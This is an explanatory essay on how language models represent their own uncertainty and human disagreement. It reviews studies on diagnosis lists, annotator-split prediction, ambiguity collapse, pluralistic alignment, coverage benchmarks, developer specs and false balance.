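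The results so far fit both explanations. The single-answer model scored 0.67 on DDXPlus when asked for three diagnoses, so it could already produce many of the alternatives without training on lists. But Puri and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, so part of the later gain could come from learning which names the dataset uses. The tendency for confidences to add up to 1, even where several answers can be correct, also looks more like a learned format than a measure of the model's own uncertainty.

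Good calibration doesn't show that a model represents ambivalence either, because another model can often supply calibrated confidence estimates for the first model's answers. In an experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did.

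A better test, similar to the comparison by Ashuach and colleagues, would use cases on which two models divide their answers differently. Suppose that before any training on lists, model X names appendicitis in 80% of its replies on one case and model Y does so in 30%. A researcher could train both to write lists of diagnoses for other patients, then ask each for a list on this one. If X gave appendicitis about 80% and Y about 30%, and this pattern held over many cases, the lists would probably draw on each model's own split. If both gave 60%, the lists would more likely reflect what the models learned in training about such patients. The researcher would also have to sample single diagnoses again after the training, since it could change the split.

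Removing information about the kidney stone from the hidden state would give stronger evidence. If the model then named a stone less often in single-diagnosis replies but still gave it a weight of 40% in the list, the list would have to come from something other than the removed information.

Successful training might cause Model X to fail this test. If 60% of such patients have appendicitis, X is rewarded for writing 60%, even if its separate replies still split 80/20. The 60% figure is better for the patient, but it would mislead a hospital that wanted to know how often X would name appendicitis if asked for one diagnosis. To make X list that frequency instead, developers would have to reward it for matching its own samples. The closest attempt so far was in the SelfReflect study, which fine-tuned a model on summaries of its sampled answers, but the training did not carry over to new questions.

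## Reporting disagreement among people

Suppose a resident asks a model whether the city should ban cars from its center, and the model replies that the issue is complex. This could mean that the model is unsure, that informed people disagree, that the question has two readings, or that several answers are right. The same four reasons can split a model's own answers, and each calls for a different reply.

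| What the hedge means | In the case of the car ban | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I am unsure" | The model doesn't know whether traffic would shrink or just move to other streets. | Give a probability and say what evidence would change it, such as traffic counts. |
| "Informed people disagree" | People who expect the same effects still weigh clean air and easy access differently. | Explain the positions and the reasons for them, and say how many people hold each. |
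| "The question has two readings" | A ban could cover every private car or exempt disabled residents. | Ask which one the resident means, or answer both. |
| "Several answers are right" | The resident wants to know how people would get to the center, and both the tram and a bicycle would do. | Recommend one or list a few, without expressing doubt. |

A figure of 60% in a reply could be the chance that traffic falls, the share of residents who favor the ban, or the share of people asking the question who mean a complete ban.

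People can disagree about a question for several reasons at once, and clarifying the question can help separate them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models and 165 crowd workers do the same. The models disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the researchers. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among the people and between people and models. Similarly, if residents stop disagreeing once they learn that the ban exempts disabled drivers, the wording was the problem. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be their values or their expectations about traffic.

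### Predicting how people will split

To report that people disagree, a model needs some estimate of how their answers divide. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on three tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying emotions in online comments, and judging which chatbot replies people prefer. The tasks covered five datasets of yes-or-no questions, and several people had labeled each item. At each model size, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, the researchers compared a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series with an RLHF model built on the same base. The RLHF model answered either immediately or after a chain of thought.

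The two main measures compare the share p of people who say yes with the share q that the model predicts. The first is the average across items of |p − q|, which is the total variation distance when there are two answers. The second is the correlation across items between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), which shows whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. The second measure ignores direction, so when 80% of people said no, a prediction of 80% yes scores the same as the correct prediction of 20% yes.

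Asking a model what share of people would say yes worked much better than sampling ten answers and counting them. On contested items, where at least a third of people held the minority view, the stated share was more accurate in 98% of comparisons.

On the same items, the reasoning models beat the RLHF models in only 18% of comparisons. The RLHF models did better with a chain of thought than with an immediate answer in 70% of comparisons. The table shows the average error in percentage points, calculated from the published results across all five datasets.

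| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, immediate answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| RLHF, chain of thought | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| RLVR-style reasoning | 24.6 | 26.4 |

When given no examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than RLHF models that answered immediately, so the harm from RLVR-style reasoning is clearest in comparison with an ordinary chain of thought. All but the largest reasoning model had learned by imitating R1's written reasoning rather than through RLVR. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this style of reasoning than about the training method.

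None of the averages is good. The minority share on these items was between a third and a half, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 points. That program would do badly on ordinary items, where people mostly agree, but the comparison shows how strongly the models overstated agreement on contested items.

Making the reasoning models think longer did not significantly reduce their error on contested items. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labeling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered people from different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, which have one right answer, encourages this assumption.

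Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels often did better than any of the large ones. On contested chatbot preferences, one small model was off by 9 points, compared with 18 for the best large model. But on contested hate speech, the best large model was more accurate.

A model can be well calibrated and still hide disagreement among people. If 60% of people call a comment hateful, researchers usually treat "hateful" as the correct label. A model that gives this label with 100% confidence then counts as perfectly calibrated on that item, even though its reply leaves out the other 40%.

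A later study, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), found more favorable results for reasoning. It compared the token probabilities of seven reasoning models before and after they reasoned, using three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another. Each question had answers from 100 people. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the split among the human answers.

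They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. The choice of reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the choice of model reading it explained 68% to 83% of the variation in distance from the human split. So the reasoning text largely determines which answer gets the most weight, while the exact weights depend mainly on the model.

Both studies can be right. Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model before and after it reasoned, whereas Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models. A reasoning model could improve as it reasons and still predict disagreement less well than an RLHF model. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, calls the results on reasoning mixed.

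Developers can also train a model to report how divided people are. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its stated confidence matches the share of people who chose its label. If three of five people call a comment offensive, "offensive, 0.6" receives the full reward of 1 and "offensive, 1.0" receives 0.6. They report that this training improved the match with human disagreement on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, with no loss of accuracy. But when a population is evenly or nearly evenly divided, the share observed with only five people per comment is typically about 22 percentage points away from the true share.

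The method also mixes up two of the four hedges. Under the prompt, confidence should depend on how clear and complete the evidence is, but the reward trains the model to report the share of people who agree. A reader who sees "0.6" will probably think the model is unsure, even if the model has correctly predicted that 40% of people would disagree.

### Settling a contested term

A model can also hide disagreement by choosing one meaning of a disputed word. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the ways people normally argue about what the word means. For example, people disagree about whether speech has to encourage violence to count as hate speech. A model that replies "Yes, this is hate speech" has applied some definition, but the reader doesn't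 learn which one or that there were others. The paper cites evidence that different models use different implicit definitions, so a platform's choice of model may affect which posts it removes.

Failing to disclose the definition behind a verdict differs from mode collapse. A model could give varied verdicts on the same post, each based on an undisclosed definition. It could also use the same definition every time but state it and mention the alternatives, which would leave the reader free to disagree.

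One of the paper's examples is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT answered that the installation could be landscaping and gave a tidy explanation, though other prompts led to the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare the possible meanings and defend a choice in public, where others could criticize or appeal it.

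Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate possible harms to the process of interpretation from possible harms to the answer itself. In the first group, people who get a ready answer may stop thinking about what a term should mean and lose practice at doing so, while the power to decide moves from courts and the public to the companies that build models. In the second, the model reduces borderline cases to a yes or a no, and its values can replace the user's. For example, an employer who asks for the most "qualified" candidate may care most about teamwork but receive a ranking based on something else.

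The remaining harms build up across society. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", the model's definition of the word becomes part of the data that later studies treat as fact. Many models might converge on one meaning of a term, or they might give different groups different meanings without the groups noticing. Settling what a term means can also break up a coalition whose members agreed on a slogan only because it was vague.

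The paper makes a conceptual argument with examples and does not measure how often these harms occur. It acknowledges that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, as people and institutions do all the time. It argues that models deserve special concern because one system answers so many people, in a confident tone and without a procedure for appeal.

One content-moderation system checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the post to human staff if the verdicts differ. This is a practical way to find borderline cases, but it will also flag some clear ones, because models sometimes change their verdict when only the wording changes.

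### The range of views or the public's proportions

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two main proposals for giving plural answers. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The paper also defines steerable pluralism, in which the model follows a particular perspective on request.

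Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton and distributional pluralism with a hypothetical question about car-free streets. Half the population wants to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain all three positions in one reply. A distributionally pluralistic model would argue for broad expansion in about 50 of 100 replies, for expansion with exemptions in about 30, and for current access in about 20.

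As with diagnoses, varied replies suit simulated surveys, but advice works better as a single reply that covers the range of views. If the model's advice varied to match the population's views, a fifth of residents would hear only the case for current access.

Both proposals require choices that the model can't make on purely technical grounds. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable if the model presents a range, or which population to use if it matches one. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model matching a population would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

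A model can also match the whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% support for a policy in one and 20% in the other. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets overall support right, at 50%, so its total variation distance is 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group.

Post-training may replace distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of variety occurs because post-training removes poor replies and produces longer ones that combine the content of several base-model replies. This change could be an improvement for a resident who reads one reply, but it doesn't explain the loss of variety on tasks where every reply gives a single short answer.

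Developers can also set the proportions themselves. Dierking and colleagues propose a training objective that maximizes reward while keeping each position's share of replies close to a chosen target. They show that, in theory, this changes how often each position appears but leaves the replies within each position the same as under ordinary reward training. In their experiments, the method moved the shares on one value closer to the target while increasing the reward on another.

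### How much of the range models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions about values and politics, and eight models from 2024 and 2025. Participants wrote their own views, voted on each other's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's reply represented them. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. They counted a view as covered if its group gave the reply an average rating of at least 4.

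In one study, participants held six distinct views on a question about gun control. A reply that represented only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and one group with a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the groups by size would raise the score to 0.66.

The models' average score was 0.39, or 0.48 with weights. A hypothetical reply that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. So the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. This may be partly because people in a large group don't all agree about whether a reply represents them.

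A reply can also seem neutral while covering few views, for example by taking a bland middle position that hardly anyone holds. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models that people rated as more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. This is weak evidence, because with only seven models a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

Other evaluations tested which positions models will argue for and how users' opinions affect their answers. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested leaned left and liberal by default. Most also would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. Successive versions of Meta's Llama covered more of the political spectrum. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models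 covered fewer views once users revealed their beliefs. A resident who mentions disliking the car ban might therefore get fewer arguments for it.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework, sets out how its models are intended to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the 2025 version, including that the model should assume an objective point of view and should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that the update was meant to let ChatGPT discuss controversial topics it had often refused, with an emphasis on neutrality and multiple perspectives.

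In October 2025, OpenAI also published a way to measure political bias. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the method penalizes a model for expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language or covering a contested topic from one side, but never defines bias. A second model grades the responses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that its instructions rely on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different politics would interpret differently. The grader has to choose one interpretation, so ambiguity collapse can also affect the test of fairness.

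Anthropic's Constitutional AI method has a model criticize and revise its own replies according to written principles. The principles that Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss are broader than OpenAI's rules on contested topics, and include choosing what is less risky for humanity in the long run. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several models applied Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what counts as benefiting humanity. He and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency to reduce, for example by making the rules more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the principle leaves a moral choice to the model, and that the choice would be harder to notice if every model made it the same way.

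OpenAI's rules specify how a model should treat contested questions, but not which questions are contested or which views are legitimate. A broad principle about humanity's benefit also leaves the model to decide whether to present several views at all.

### False balance

Reporting every disagreement could mislead people and waste their time. If someone asks whether exhaust fumes damage the lungs, a reply that gives equal space to "yes" and "no" misrepresents the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could create false balance in this way if developers define the range of reasonable answers badly.

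Some evidence suggests that models can overstate disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that training small models on how annotators split over sexism in Arabic comments improved predictions on contested comments but worsened them on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators had. In a test of legal reasoning, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models and people most often disagreed because the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" while the person chose a side.

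The best reply to this objection is that a model can state how much support each answer has and why people disagree. For the car ban, it could report that half of residents want a broad ban, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, and that they mostly agree about air quality but disagree about access. This gives the resident much more information than "there are good points on both sides", without implying that the three positions are equally popular.

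However, popular support is different from evidence. If 30% of residents believed that exhaust fumes were harmless, the model could report the figure but should still say those residents are wrong. A reply about the ban therefore has to separate factual questions from questions of value.

The weights also have to be accurate. Sorensen and colleagues note that language models have difficulty expressing certainty, and GPT-4o's descriptions of American opinion contained large errors. A model that can look up a survey should cite it instead of estimating. For minor disagreements, a short answer may be enough if the user can ask for more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a control that switches between the model's best guess and the alternatives.

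A model can report public opinion accurately without revealing its own leaning. It might have learned the balanced reply as a script, and its leaning could show only in other tasks, such as drafting a city traffic plan. A researcher could look for the leaning by comparing plans the model writes from prompts that don't mention the controversy.

A model could report its own leaning along with the disagreement among people, for example by adding that it would recommend exemptions in about nine of ten replies if it had to choose. But OpenAI's evaluation penalizes personal political opinions, so training a model to do well on it could discourage that addition.
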